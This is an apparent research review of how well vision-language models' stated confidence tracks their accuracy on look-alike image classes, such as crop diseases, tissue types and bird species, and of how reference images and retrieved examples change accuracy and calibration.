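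These questions were easy, even though the dishes in Food-101 can be hard to tell apart. The three wrong options came at random from the other 100 dishes, so lookalikes can have appeared in only a few questions. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, answered 99% of the questions correctly on the original photographs.

The model's mean stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. On the original photographs, this was about nine points below its accuracy. On the darkest photographs, accuracy fell to 22% but mean stated confidence was still 0.87, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.650.

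The study's title refers to ranking. The study compares the AUROC of the stated confidence with the AUROC of the answer's average token probability. The number of wrong answers used to calculate each AUROC matters a great deal.

| Condition | Wrong answers out of 100 | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
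| Medium low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

On the original photographs, the 0.92 means only that one wrong answer had a lower token probability than about 92% of the right ones. The study's interval of 0.86 to 0.97 is far too narrow, because resampling the same 100 answers can't show what token probability a second mistake would have. The conditions with 7 to 13 mistakes are better evidence that token probability tracks correctness, but they all use the same 100 photographs, so some of the mistakes may be repeated across conditions.

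In severe low light, the only condition with many mistakes, stated confidence ranked the answers at least as well as token probability did. The interval for stated confidence ran from 0.54 to 0.80, so it was probably better than chance. This weakens the claim that the model has information about its errors that is missing from its stated confidence. Token probability picked out the rare mistakes on easy questions, but there is no sign that it would do so on questions the model often gets wrong, such as those about look-alike diseases.

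The comparison also covers only one model, Qwen2-VL, because the second, SmolVLM, usually named the dish without giving a number. With the best of three prompts, SmolVLM stated a usable confidence in only one of five trials. According to the study, Qwen2-VL's constant confidence near 0.90 may come partly from the prompt, which included worked examples.

### Nine kinds of tissue

The study of colorectal tissue by Sinhal and colleagues is the best evidence available on fine-grained classes because it has look-alike classes, thousands of images and many model errors. It compares the 27-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma and Gemma-3, the general-purpose model from which Google developed MedGemma. Both models received the same prompt, without reference examples. The prompt listed the nine tissue types with visual cues for each and asked for a label, a confidence from 0 to 100 and one sentence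 of reasoning. The table shows results for 10,004 images and for a second collection of 7,180 images from other patients.

| | MedGemma | Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first / second collection | 40.6% / 35.2% | 35.5% / 30.9% |
| ECE, on about 2,000 images from the first collection | 0.553 | 0.535 |
| AUROC, first / second collection | 0.499 / 0.528 | 0.698 / 0.709 |
| Different confidence values used, first collection | 4 | 9 |

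Gemma-3 and MedGemma are about equally overconfident. Gemma-3's confidence separates right from wrong answers fairly well, but MedGemma's is 0.95 for nearly every image and hardly separates them. Gemma-3's confidence also separated right from wrong answers among images it gave the same label, with an AUROC of 0.96 for those it labelled as lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, and 0.75 for those it labelled as smooth muscle. Its ranking therefore doesn't come simply from higher confidence in the tissues it recognises best.

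Sinhal and colleagues tested whether stated confidence could be used to choose which images a specialist should check. If the specialist takes the 15% of images with the lowest confidence, Gemma-3's accuracy on the rest is 40.4%, up from 35.5% on all images, and MedGemma's is 40.7%, up from 40.6%. Ranking MedGemma's answers by how often it has been right when naming that tissue works much better than ranking them by stated confidence. Neither model is accurate enough for this use. A small classifier trained on labelled tissue images got 91.1% of the second collection right.

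MedGemma's failure depends on the prompt. Sinhal and colleagues had chosen their original prompt for its F1 score, the best in a pilot, and had not looked at confidence. They later tried other prompts on 1,800 images from each collection. One listed the tissues alphabetically, required step-by-step reasoning and gave rules for telling similar tissues apart. With this prompt, the AUROC of MedGemma's stated confidence rose to 0.612 on the first collection and 0.645 on the second, but accuracy fell to about 27%.

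MedGemma can produce a confidence that ranks its answers, but simpler changes did not get it to do so. Instructing it to state a lower confidence when the image was ambiguous moved the mean from 0.952 to 0.951. Four paraphrases of the original prompt gave AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.57.

For Gemma-3, the token probability predicted correctness no better than the stated number did, with AUROCs of 0.667 and 0.690 against 0.701 and 0.709 on about 2,000 images from each collection. MedGemma's token probability was misleading on the second collection. Its "smooth muscle" answers had an average probability of 0.94, but only 13% of them were right. Its "background" and "adipose" (fat) answers averaged 0.81 and 0.84, and 88% were right. Yax and colleagues found the same pattern in text models, where confidence followed how firmly a model favoured an answer, even a wrong one.

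These token results are less certain because the service returned only the 20 most likely tokens, so the probabilities of some tissues were missing. The second collection also comes from just 25 slides, so a few unusual slides could have produced MedGemma's reversal. Even so, the large advantage that Dang and colleagues measured for token probabilities on multiple-choice questions did not appear on these look-alike classes.

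### Where people disagree too

Some images are ambiguous even to people, and a model's stated confidence should be lower for those. Tanoglidis, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See Dwarf Galaxies the Way We Do?*, could test this with an unusually large number of human judgements. Dwarf galaxies are small and very faint, and most of the thousands of candidates found in sky surveys are false alarms. More than 1,650 volunteers had used diagnostic plots to vote on whether each candidate was a dwarf galaxy or junk, with 25 votes per candidate.

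OpenAI's GPT-5-mini received the same plots for 43,677 candidates, with written instructions much like the volunteers'. For each candidate, it gave an answer, a confidence level in words and an explanation. It labelled 12,599 candidates as dwarfs. The model was more likely to call a candidate a dwarf, and its stated confidence was higher, when a larger share of volunteers had voted for that candidate.

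However, the model gave high confidence to only 135 of its "dwarf" answers, about 1%. Tanoglidis and colleagues conclude that this limits its practical use, since an astronomer choosing telescope targets would get little help with the other 12,464.

Whether 135 is too few depends on how many of the candidates are real, which can't be determined from the votes. The model also recognised 55 of 57 known dwarf galaxies, but the study doesn't report the model's confidence on these 57. If it rated most of them "high", the label would be a good guide to the best targets despite being rare. The study could not calculate an ECE or AUROC without true answers for the other candidates.

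Tanoglidis and colleagues ran the model ten times on each of 4,000 candidates and counted how often it answered "dwarf". On average, the count was higher for candidates that more volunteers had accepted. But among candidates with the same count, some had been accepted by few volunteers and others by nearly all, so the count was a poor guide to any single candidate.

Results were worse on photographs of skin conditions. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on pictures taken by patients. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, as dermatologists had for the same pictures. When the models saw only the photographs for 78 cases, their first diagnosis was among those listed by either of two dermatologists 34% to 55% of the time, compared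 with 58% for a third dermatologist. The models' confidence ratings were too high for this level of agreement and had almost no relation to how difficult the case was.

The contrast with the galaxies may come partly from how difficulty was measured. Twenty-five votes show fairly precisely how ambiguous an image is, but three dermatologists can agree or disagree by chance. With so few opinions, the correlation would be weaker even if confidence did follow difficulty. This can't explain why the ratings were too high, though.

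### Birds and other animals

Birds would be a good test, since many species differ only in small details and experts have labelled large numbers of photographs. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,442 species. GPT-5 named the right species in 10.4% of the photographs and the right genus, a group of closely related species, in 45.6%. The researchers did not ask the models to state their confidence, so the results don't show whether GPT-5's confidence would have matched its accuracy on the genus or on the species.

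Lawrence and colleagues instead calculated a probability for each species, which did help to rank GPT-5's answers. As they dropped the least certain answers step by step, accuracy averaged over the steps was 21.5%, about double the overall accuracy.

The probabilities could not identify unanswerable photographs. The collection includes 3,253 of these, for example because identification would require the bird's song or the decisive feature is out of view. The six VLMs scored between 39 and 46 at separating them from answerable photographs, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, so they were slightly more certain about the unanswerable ones. This may be because those photographs show more familiar birds. GPT-5 named the right genus for 58.6% of them, 13 percentage points more than for the answerable ones.

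A refusal is also a kind of stated confidence, and how often models refused depended heavily on the wording of the request. When Lawrence and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refuse if unsure, it declined 67% of the unanswerable photographs on average, up from 15%. The rate for InternVL3-8B, another small model, ranged from roughly 3% to 23% across requests that meant the same thing. These figures don't measure how often the same instructions made a model refuse to name birds it could have identified.

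For other animals, there is good evidence on how poor photographs affect accuracy, but none on how they affect confidence. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on choosing among 96 species. Qwen3-VL-8B got 56.5% right on clear photographs and 34.2% on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. If its stated confidence stayed the same, as Qwen2-VL's did on dark images, its overconfidence would grow by about 22 percentage points.

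### Models from late 2026

Most of the models described so far are small or more than a year old. *EarthRecord* (2026), which tests AI agents on satellite images from four decades, includes several current models. Each agent stated a confidence between 0 and 1 with its answer. The agents could calculate some answers from recorded data but needed a map for others.

| Model | AUROC | Calculated answers: confidence / accuracy | Answers from a map: confidence / accuracy |
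|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.71 / 95.9% | 0.62 / 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.71 / 94.2% | 0.63 / 78.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.88 / 94.9% | 0.82 / 87.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.76 | 0.88 / 93.9% | 0.77 / 80.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.70 | 0.62 / 85.0% | 0.45 / 60.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.67 | 0.78 / 79.2% | 0.55 / 51.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.94 / 91.8% | 0.91 / 66.1% |

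The three Claude models were underconfident by 15 to 25 points, whereas earlier tests usually found overconfidence. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol were slightly underconfident, and only Gemini 3 Flash was far too confident, by 25 points on the map questions. Stated confidence also separated correct from incorrect answers better than in most earlier tests. Part of the AUROC may come from models recognising that the map questions were harder, since every model was less confident and less accurate on them.

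On harder images, models again show the usual overconfidence. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 161 tasks with laboratory images, such as comparing bands on a gel or counting cells. The best two, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, got 26.5% right. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the prompt defined 4 as "likely correct". Even among answers rated 4 or 5, no model was right more than about 30% of the time.

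The ratings still carried some information. For seven of the nine models in the confidence analysis, answers rated 4 or 5 were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5 rated more than 96% of their answers 4 or 5, which left too few other answers to compare.

Neither test involves naming look-alike classes, so a model that is underconfident on satellite images may not be underconfident on photos of leaves. In the crop disease tests by Roy and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right 42.8% and 50.7% of the time. If it stated the same confidence there as on the satellite images, 0.62 to 0.71, it would be overconfident by 11 to 28 percentage points.

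### The measurements compared

The table separates the level of the stated confidence from its ranking. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Study | Model | Images | Accuracy | Level | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xuan and colleagues | GPT-4.1 / o3 | Exam-style questions | 65.0% / 73.7% | ECE 0.321 / 0.047 | – |
| *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* | Qwen2-VL-2B | 100 dishes, original / very dark | 99% / 22% | ECE 0.090 (too low) / 0.650 (too high) | AUROC 0.49 / 0.68 |
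| Sinhal and colleagues | MedGemma / Gemma-3 | 10,004 tissue images | 40.6% / 35.5% | ECE 0.553 / 0.535 (both too high) | AUROC 0.50 / 0.70 |
| Tanoglidis and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 43,677 galaxy candidates | Mostly unknown | "High" for 1% of "dwarf" answers | Rises with human votes |
| Dolphin and Knowles | Three commercial models | 78 skin cases | 34–55% agreement with dermatologists | Too high | Almost unrelated to difficulty |
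| *EarthRecord* | Claude Sonnet 5.5 / Gemini 3 Flash | Satellite images | 78–96% / 66–92% | 16–25 points too low / 2–25 points too high | AUROC 0.84 / 0.67 |
| Lau and colleagues | Nine recent models | 161 laboratory tasks | At most 26.5% | Far too high | High ratings 6–20 points more accurate, for seven models |

The studies mostly agree that stated confidence usually changes much less than accuracy does, so models tend to be overconfident on hard images and can be underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard-easy effect. The main exception is o3, whose confidence fell substantially on harder tests. Look-alike classes are hard, so it is safer to assume that models are overconfident on them.

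Studies differ on how well stated confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, with AUROCs from chance to 0.84. Model size does not explain this variation. MedGemma and Gemma-3 are the same size and received the same prompt and images, yet only one model's confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones. The difference probably comes from their training, but Sinhal and colleagues can't be certain because they used both models through an online service that does not identify the exact versions it runs. Among the Claude models, Haiku, the smallest, had the lowest AUROC, but Sonnet did better than the larger Opus.

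Poor image quality harms calibration mainly when it lowers a model's accuracy without lowering its confidence. Severe darkness did this to Qwen2-VL, but under the other five degradations its accuracy stayed at 87% or higher and its calibration suffered little. Poor image quality can't fully explain overconfidence, since MedGemma was almost as overconfident on undegraded tissue images.

The prompt can determine whether stated confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, as with MedGemma, but it has had less effect on the overall level of confidence. Xuan and colleagues asked a model to describe the image and rate its confidence in the description before answering the question. On problems from several fields, this lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 0.431 to 0.365. Accuracy also rose by 3.3 points, which would account for about half of the improvement in ECE even if stated confidence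 had not changed.

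## The number of reference examples

Reference examples usually help a model name more diseases correctly. If its stated confidence stayed the same, each percentage point of accuracy gained would reduce its overconfidence gap by one point. However, the examples can also raise its confidence. Several studies report how accuracy changes with the number of examples, but there is almost no evidence on how confidence changes.

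### All at once or one at a time

The usual method puts all the examples into one prompt. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models use these examples, presents each one as the word "image", the picture, the word "label" and the class name. The prompt ends with the image to be classified and a blank label for the model to fill in. The model's weights don't change, so nothing carries over to the next query.

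De Senneville and colleagues replaced the class names with made-up words, so that the model had to learn the classes from the examples. With three classes to choose from, the 3-billion-parameter version of Ministral 3 was right 34.4% of the time with one example per class, hardly better than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 77.2% with two examples per class and 85.4% with five. Their analysis suggests that the model compresses the images into a few features that separate the classes, then uses these features to find the examples most similar to the new image.

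"Five examples" in that study means five per class, or 15 images, whereas a reference budget of k means k images in total. A budget of eight can therefore cover at most eight of the 25 soybean diseases.

*SAGE* uses the other method, in which an agent views the references one at a time. The agent starts with the test photograph, the list of diseases and reference image files sorted by disease. It opens a file, compares it with the test photograph in writing, and decides which to open next. The prompt requires it to view one reference for each leading candidate before viewing a second for any of them. When candidates are close, the agent should choose the disease whose reference looks most like the test photograph, even if the written symptoms favor another. It must use its whole budget of views and end with a disease name, a confidence and a short explanation. The number of images viewed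 is only approximately k, since five of the 17 published traces list one view more or fewer than the budget.

Each image adds roughly 550 tokens to a query for the small VLMs tested in *Instruction Distillation* (Jindal, Pal and Chowdhury, 2026). A query took about 570 tokens without examples, 3,400 with five and 6,200 with ten.

Viewing references one at a time costs more because it requires a new model call after every view, and each call includes the earlier images. At 550 tokens per image, a single prompt with eight references has about 5,000 tokens. An agent that resends everything at each step processes about 25,000, plus its own notes, although providers often charge less for repeated input. In *SAGE*, a diagnosis with eight references cost $0.21 on average with Claude Sonnet and about twice as much with Claude Opus.

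### Accuracy in SAGE

The main experiment in *SAGE* used Sonnet on four crops, with and without a knowledge base. The knowledge base describes each disease's symptoms and indexes the diseases by the part of the plant they affect. A language model extracted the symptoms from web pages, with a supporting quotation for each claim. An agronomist who checked the claims for five crops agreed with 70% to 90% of them, depending on the crop.

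| Crop (diseases, test images) | Knowledge base | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean (25, 74) | No | 31.1% | 40.5% | 37.8% | 45.9% |
| | Yes | 45.2% | 41.9% | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| Corn (30, 88) | No | 42.0% | 43.2% | 46.6% | 52.3% |
| | Yes | 51.1% | 52.3% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Tomato (20, 88) | No | 52.3% | 54.5% | 61.4% | 67.0% |
| | Yes | 52.3% | 54.5% | 64.8% | 76.1% |
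| Mango (4, 40) | No | 92.5% | 85.0% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| | Yes | 87.5% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 97.5% |

Without the knowledge base, eight references raised accuracy by 10.0 points on average. Eight references and the knowledge base together raised it by 16.2 points. The abstract attributes all 16.2 points to symptom knowledge, but the references alone provide 10.0 of them, so the knowledge base adds 6.2 points at k = 8.

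The benefit of references varies a lot between crops. When Sonnet already had the knowledge base, eight references added 24 points on tomato but only about 3 on soybean. Accuracy also doesn't rise steadily with the number of references. On soybean without the knowledge base, it fell from 40.5% with one reference to 37.8% with four, but this is a difference of two photographs and well within chance variation.

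The choice of test images probably favours the knowledge base. Before splitting the collection into reference and test images, the researchers had a VLM remove every image that did not match the written symptoms of its disease. This filter will also have removed some of the atypical cases in which a model should have low confidence.

References and descriptions together reduced one systematic error. Without either, Sonnet misidentified 14 soybean photographs of other conditions as sudden death syndrome. With the knowledge base and 16 references, it made this error on only three, according to the *SAGE* project page.

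### Does it help to choose the references?

*SAGE* also tested a single-pass method, in which Sonnet received k randomly chosen references in one prompt and answered without the step-by-step comparison. An earlier version of *SAGE* reports results for up to 16 references on soybean, corn and mango, the three crops tested with both methods. The table gives the average gain in percentage points over the agent with no references and no knowledge base.

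| Method | k = 0 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, no knowledge base | +3.6 | +8.1 | +8.6 |
| Agent, no knowledge base | 0 | +8.4 | +10.9 |
| Agent with knowledge base | +5.9 | +13.6 | +15.2 |

*SAGE* attributes the agent's better results to its ability to choose which references to compare. But at k = 8, the agent without the knowledge base was only 0.3 points ahead of the single pass, far too little to show any advantage. With the knowledge base, the agent led by 5.5 points, so nearly all of that lead comes from the knowledge base. *SAGE* did not test the single-pass version with the knowledge base, which might have helped it just as much.

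Choosing the references made surprisingly little difference. If a random reference is equally likely to show any of the 25 soybean diseases, eight random references include the right disease only 28% of the time. An agent that picks references by the symptoms it sees should find the right disease more often. One possible reason is that the agent was less accurate to begin with. On soybean with no references, it got 31.1% right and the single pass got 41.9%, although both had only the photograph and the list of diseases.

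Doubling the number of reference examples from eight to 16 added 2.5 points for the agent without the knowledge base and 1.6 points with it. A better model can help more than extra references. On soybean, Opus with the knowledge base and eight references reached 62.2%, compared with 51.4% for Sonnet with 16.

### Other fine-grained image sets

Some of the *SAGE* researchers had earlier built AgEval, a benchmark of plant stress. *Leveraging Vision Language Models for Specialized Agricultural Tasks* (Arshad, Jubery et al., 2024), which introduced the benchmark, tested six models on seven identification tasks, whose subjects included leaf diseases, seed defects, weeds and insects. Each task had 100 images, and the reference examples were chosen at random.

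Eight examples raised GPT-4o's average F1 score from 46.2 to 73.4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 46.0 to 58.2. Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model, improved only from 32.9 to 35.1. The gains also depended on the task. On soybean diseases, GPT-4o's score rose from 3.7 to 63.0, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 8.5 to 11.1 on the same images.

Arshad and colleagues then separated the queries by whether any of the examples belonged to the true class. With one to eight examples, F1 rose by 15.4 points on average when at least one did, and fell by 0.1 points when none did. Adding examples therefore helps largely because it makes including one from the true class more likely. With four classes, the chance that a random set includes one rises from 25% with one example to 90% with eight. With 30 classes, it rises from 3% to 24%.

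A model could also score well on these queries by copying the example's label without looking at the image. The single-example results suggest that this explains little of the gain. F1 rose by 21.7 points when the example was of the true class and fell by 2.0 points when it was of another class. If we treat F1 as accuracy, a model with a baseline of 44% would have to copy blindly in about 39% of its answers to gain 21.7 points. Copying at that rate would lower its score by about 17 points when the example was of another class. The calculation is rough because the figures are averages over small groups of images.

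Jindal and colleagues instead used a CLIP model to choose the K training images most similar to each test image as examples. The table shows accuracy averaged over seven image sets, including pets, flowers and Food-101, and separately for the hardest set, which has 100 types of aircraft.

| Reference images | Gemma-3-4B, average | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average | Gemma-3-4B, aircraft | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, aircraft |
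|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.3% | 71.6% | 25.7% | 47.9% |
| 5 | 78.2% | 81.2% | 40.1% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 79.8% | 82.9% | 43.7% | 62.2% |

Most of the gain comes from the first five images. The first one alone can make a large difference, as on Food-101, where Gemma went from 11.0% to 76.3%. The zero-shot prompt contained only the image and a brief instruction, so part of that jump may have come from the example showing the model what kind of name to give, rather than from better recognition of food.

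*Instruction Distillation* mainly proposes replacing each reference image with a written rule of about 95 tokens. The model writes one rule for each training image in advance. Each rule describes the class, how it differs from similar classes and a common confusion. Ten rules take about as many tokens as two images. Gemma's average accuracy was 75.9% with ten rules and 56.3% with one image.

The comparison overstates the advantage of the rules, because three reduced-size images used even fewer tokens than the ten rules and reached 74.0%. Most of the 20-point difference therefore comes from seeing more than one example. Increasing the number of rules to 25 didn't help either, as Gemma's accuracy was 75.8%. Combining five full-size images with three rules gave 80.6%, 2.4 points more than the five images alone. Reducing the images is probably riskier for leaf diseases, where the classification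 can depend on a few dark specks.

Some models get worse with more examples. *QCalEval* (2026), a benchmark of plots from quantum computing experiments, gave models up to five examples. Gemini's score rose from 44 to 85 and Gemma-4-31B's from 49 to 82, but models in the Qwen3.5, MiniCPM-o and Kimi-VL families did best with one example and declined after that. For these models, adding examples could widen the overconfidence gap even if their confidence stayed the same.

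### Ten more points of accuracy

When references change both confidence and accuracy, the overconfidence gap changes as follows:

change in gap = change in mean confidence − change in accuracy

In *SAGE*, eight references without the knowledge base raised accuracy from about 54% to 64%, averaged over the four crops. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy shrinks only if mean confidence rises by less than ten points. Suppose mean confidence was 0.80 without references, a gap of 0.26. If eight references raise it to 0.85, the gap falls to 0.21. At 0.90 the gap is still 0.26, and at 0.95 it grows to 0.31.

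If a model's average confidence is already 0.92, it can rise by at most eight points, so a ten-point gain in accuracy must narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. The narrower gap would not show that the model had become better at judging its own answers.

The gap between average confidence and accuracy can also shrink while the confidence becomes less useful. Suppose that without references a model classifies 54 of 100 photographs correctly, with an average confidence of 0.83 when it is right and 0.76 when it is wrong. With eight references, it classifies 64 correctly, and the averages are 0.88 and 0.87. The gap falls from 0.26 to 0.24, but the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers shrinks from seven points to one. A grower who receives a wrong answer now sees a confidence of 0.87 on average, up from 0.76.

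References could shrink or widen the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Stated confidence usually changes less than accuracy when the difficulty of the images changes, which suggests that the gap would shrink. But it could also widen, because one of the eight references will always look most like the test photograph, even if none shows the right disease, and the *SAGE* prompt has the agent decide by that resemblance.

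### The published traces

*SAGE* required a confidence value with every answer but published the values only in its 17 example traces. The traces come from eight photographs, five of which appear in more than one setting.

| Photograph | Sonnet with knowledge base, k = 4 | Sonnet without knowledge base | Opus with knowledge base, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean, bacterial blight | 0.82, right | 0.87, right (k = 4) | 0.92, right |
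| Soybean, anthracnose | 0.88, wrong | 0.62, wrong (k = 4) | 0.92, wrong |
| Corn, anthracnose | 0.42, right | 0.52, right (k = 8) | 0.95, right |
| Corn, Aspergillus ear rot | 0.50, wrong | 0.82, wrong (k = 8) | 0.55, wrong |
| Mango, anthracnose | 0.93, right | 0.95, right (k = 8) | – |

The three remaining traces are a right answer for the frogeye leaf, with confidence 0.93, and wrong answers for two mango leaves, with confidences 0.90 and 0.72. Across all 17 traces, mean confidence was 0.81 for the nine right answers and 0.74 for the eight wrong ones. The lowest confidence, 0.42, was for a right answer.

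These numbers can't serve as estimates because the researchers picked the traces to illustrate successes and failures, so the share of right answers reflects their selection. No two traces for the same photograph differ only in k, since the knowledge base or the model always changes too. On the two corn photographs and the mango leaf, Sonnet was more confident with eight references and no knowledge base than with four references and the knowledge base. The differences were 0.10, 0.32 and 0.02, but removing the knowledge base could have caused them.

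The traces help show how references can affect confidence. On the soybean stems with anthracnose, Sonnet with the knowledge base used all four views on white mould and charcoal rot references, so it never saw one for anthracnose. It described one charcoal rot picture as an almost perfect match and stated a confidence of 0.88. Opus opened two anthracnose references, but these showed green stems with pods, a different stage of the disease. It rejected them and answered charcoal rot with a confidence of 0.92.

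Opus's confidence of 0.95 on the corn stalks has a different explanation. Its last reference image showed dry stalks on wooden boards over rocks, with a background nearly identical to the test photograph's, so the two pictures probably come from the same series. The high confidence was justified here, but the reference set will not contain such a close match for a farmer's photograph.

More references can also leave a model unsure. On the ear of corn with Aspergillus rot, Opus viewed seven references and noted that none was a strong match. It used its last view on a second Fusarium picture and answered Fusarium with a confidence of only 0.55. The answer was wrong, but the low confidence was a sign that it might be.

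### Calibration error against k

No published study appears to report how a VLM's calibration on look-alike classes changes with the number of reference images. Neither version of *SAGE* nor its project page contains a calibration analysis. AgEval prompted models only for the class name, and *Instruction Distillation* reports accuracy and cost but not calibration.

Studies of text models have measured calibration with different numbers of examples, mostly using token probabilities, and their results conflict. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) used up to eight examples and found that accuracy and calibration error usually rose together when there were few examples. Both increased markedly with the first example. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, found that accuracy typically rose with more examples,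 while ECE improved little and sometimes moved erratically. On one task, ECE got worse although accuracy was stable.

*Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) found that ECE fell as the number of examples grew, but a second measure, which averages the errors on right and wrong answers with equal weight, did not improve. The suggested reason is that examples make a model more confident even in its answers to questions it can't solve. Similarly, for the 100 photographs above, the gap falls from 0.26 to 0.24, but the equal-weight error rises from 0.465 to 0.495.

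Only *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tested stated confidence, using three examples and three small or medium-sized models. On mathematical word problems, the examples slightly improved the Brier score of all three models, such as from 0.046 to 0.043 for Qwen3-8B. On trivia questions, they worsened the score of all three, such as from 0.246 to 0.272 for Qwen3-8B. Trivia seems closer to naming a disease, since both depend on knowing a particular fact, but neither the word problems nor the trivia questions involved images.

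In *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), CLIP-style models became both more accurate and better calibrated as the number of training images per class grew. However, the method trains part of the model's input and explicitly optimizes for good calibration, whereas adding examples to a prompt does neither.

Publishing the confidence values from *SAGE* would be the quickest way to get a first answer for images. The four crops have 290 test images in total, which gives about 2,300 answers across four budgets, with and without the knowledge base, each with a confidence value. If eight references change whether the answer is correct on a quarter of the images, the data pooled across crops would determine the change in the gap to within about six points either way. That is enough to tell whether a ten-point gain in accuracy comes with a corresponding change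 in the gap for the four crops together, but not for any single crop.

A new experiment should give one model the same photographs at every budget and word the confidence question the same way each time. Each larger reference set should contain the smaller one, so that the extra images are the only change. About 400 photographs would narrow the uncertainty to five points, and at *SAGE*'s prices all eight combinations of budget and knowledge base would cost less than $700. The results should include the gap, the AUROC and the mean confidence in wrong answers at each k.

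A further condition would test whether the references justify the model's increase in confidence. The model would receive eight references that all show diseases other than the correct one, as can happen when retrieval fails to find the correct disease. These references can still help it rule out candidates, so accuracy might rise a little. If confidence rises as much as it does with a reference of the true disease, the model is responding to the presence of references rather than their content.

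## Retrieved references that help and references that mislead

Randomly chosen references often leave out the true disease, so many systems search a collection for examples that resemble the photograph. This makes the references more likely to include the right disease, but the search always returns something, even when the collection contains nothing suitable.

### How the search works

To retrieve examples, the system first converts the query photograph into either an embedding, which is a list of numbers, or a written description. It then scores every stored example by its similarity to the query. For embeddings, the usual score is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. For descriptions, a common choice is BM25, which counts the words that two texts share and gives rare words more weight, so "pustule" counts for more than "brown". Finally, the system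 passes the few highest-scoring examples to the model with their labels.

A query is a hit if at least one retrieved reference has the true label, and a miss otherwise. If the four references retrieved for a frogeye leaf are labeled "brown spot", "frogeye", "brown spot" and "Phyllosticta", the query is a hit, even though only one label is correct. If all four were labeled "brown spot", it would be a miss. A grower who doesn't know the true disease can't tell a hit from a miss.

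### Four labelled descriptions

Roy and colleagues designed MACE to add individual cases to a general description of each disease. Claude Sonnet 5.5 described four images of each disease without seeing their labels, and the researchers stored each description with the correct label. For each new photograph, Sonnet wrote a description in the same way, and BM25 retrieved the four most similar stored descriptions. The diagnosing model then received the photograph, the candidate diseases, the symptom knowledge from *SAGE*, and the four retrieved descriptions with their labels, but not the reference images.

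Of the 1,600 photographs of ten crops, 1,000 came from collections that had also supplied images for the memory. The other 600 came from collections that the researchers had kept out of the memory.

| What the model received besides the photograph | Sonnet, familiar | Sonnet, held-out | Haiku, familiar | Haiku, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates and symptom knowledge | 42.8% | 50.7% | 37.0% | 42.5% |
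| The same and four retrieved labels | 55.8% | 54.8% | 49.1% | 50.3% |
| The same and four labels with descriptions | 62.2% | 57.0% | 55.5% | 53.5% |

Labels supplied about two thirds of Sonnet's gain on both familiar and held-out collections. Descriptions added another 6.4 points on familiar collections and 2.2 points on held-out ones, though the 2.2-point gain could be chance. In a smaller test with 400 photographs, descriptions without labels left accuracy close to the baseline, as did randomly chosen entries. Shuffling the labels among the retrieved entries lowered accuracy, so wrong labels can cause the model to misclassify photographs it would otherwise get right.

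On held-out collections, Sonnet gained about 21 points for rice, mango and tomato but nothing on average for the other seven crops, whose held-out photographs all came from the Bugwood image collection. The memory corrected 31 of Sonnet's Bugwood answers and made another 31 wrong. The search found the true disease for only about two thirds of the Bugwood photographs, 18 points less often than for the other three crops. Bugwood itself seems to be the difficulty, since Sonnet gained strongly on the same seven crops in familiar collections. But no crop had held-out images from both Bugwood and another source, which a direct test would need.

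### The cost of a miss

When the search missed, both models did worse with the memory than without it, on both familiar and held-out collections. Three of the four losses were statistically significant. The exception was Sonnet on held-out collections, which lost 6.7 points, with an interval from a loss of 13.6 to a gain of 0.2. The comparison uses the same photographs with and without the memory, so the difficulty of the photographs alone can't explain the losses.

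When Roy and colleagues allowed at most one reference per disease, the four references included the true disease more often, but Sonnet's accuracy on familiar collections fell by about eight points. This is probably because the rule removes repetition. Three "frogeye" labels and one "brown spot" label favour frogeye, while four different labels only narrow the choice to four diseases. This fits the main test, where the gain over the baseline was 10 to 20 points larger when at least two references showed the true disease than when only one did. However, the trial of the rule covered only 200 photographs from five crops, and the rule also changed which references the model saw, so lost repetition may not explain the whole drop.

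Other ways of choosing the four entries made little difference. BM25 already placed the true disease among its top 20 entries for nearly every photograph, so a better rule only had to reorder those 20. Adding image similarity to the score produced slightly more hits but no clear gain in accuracy.

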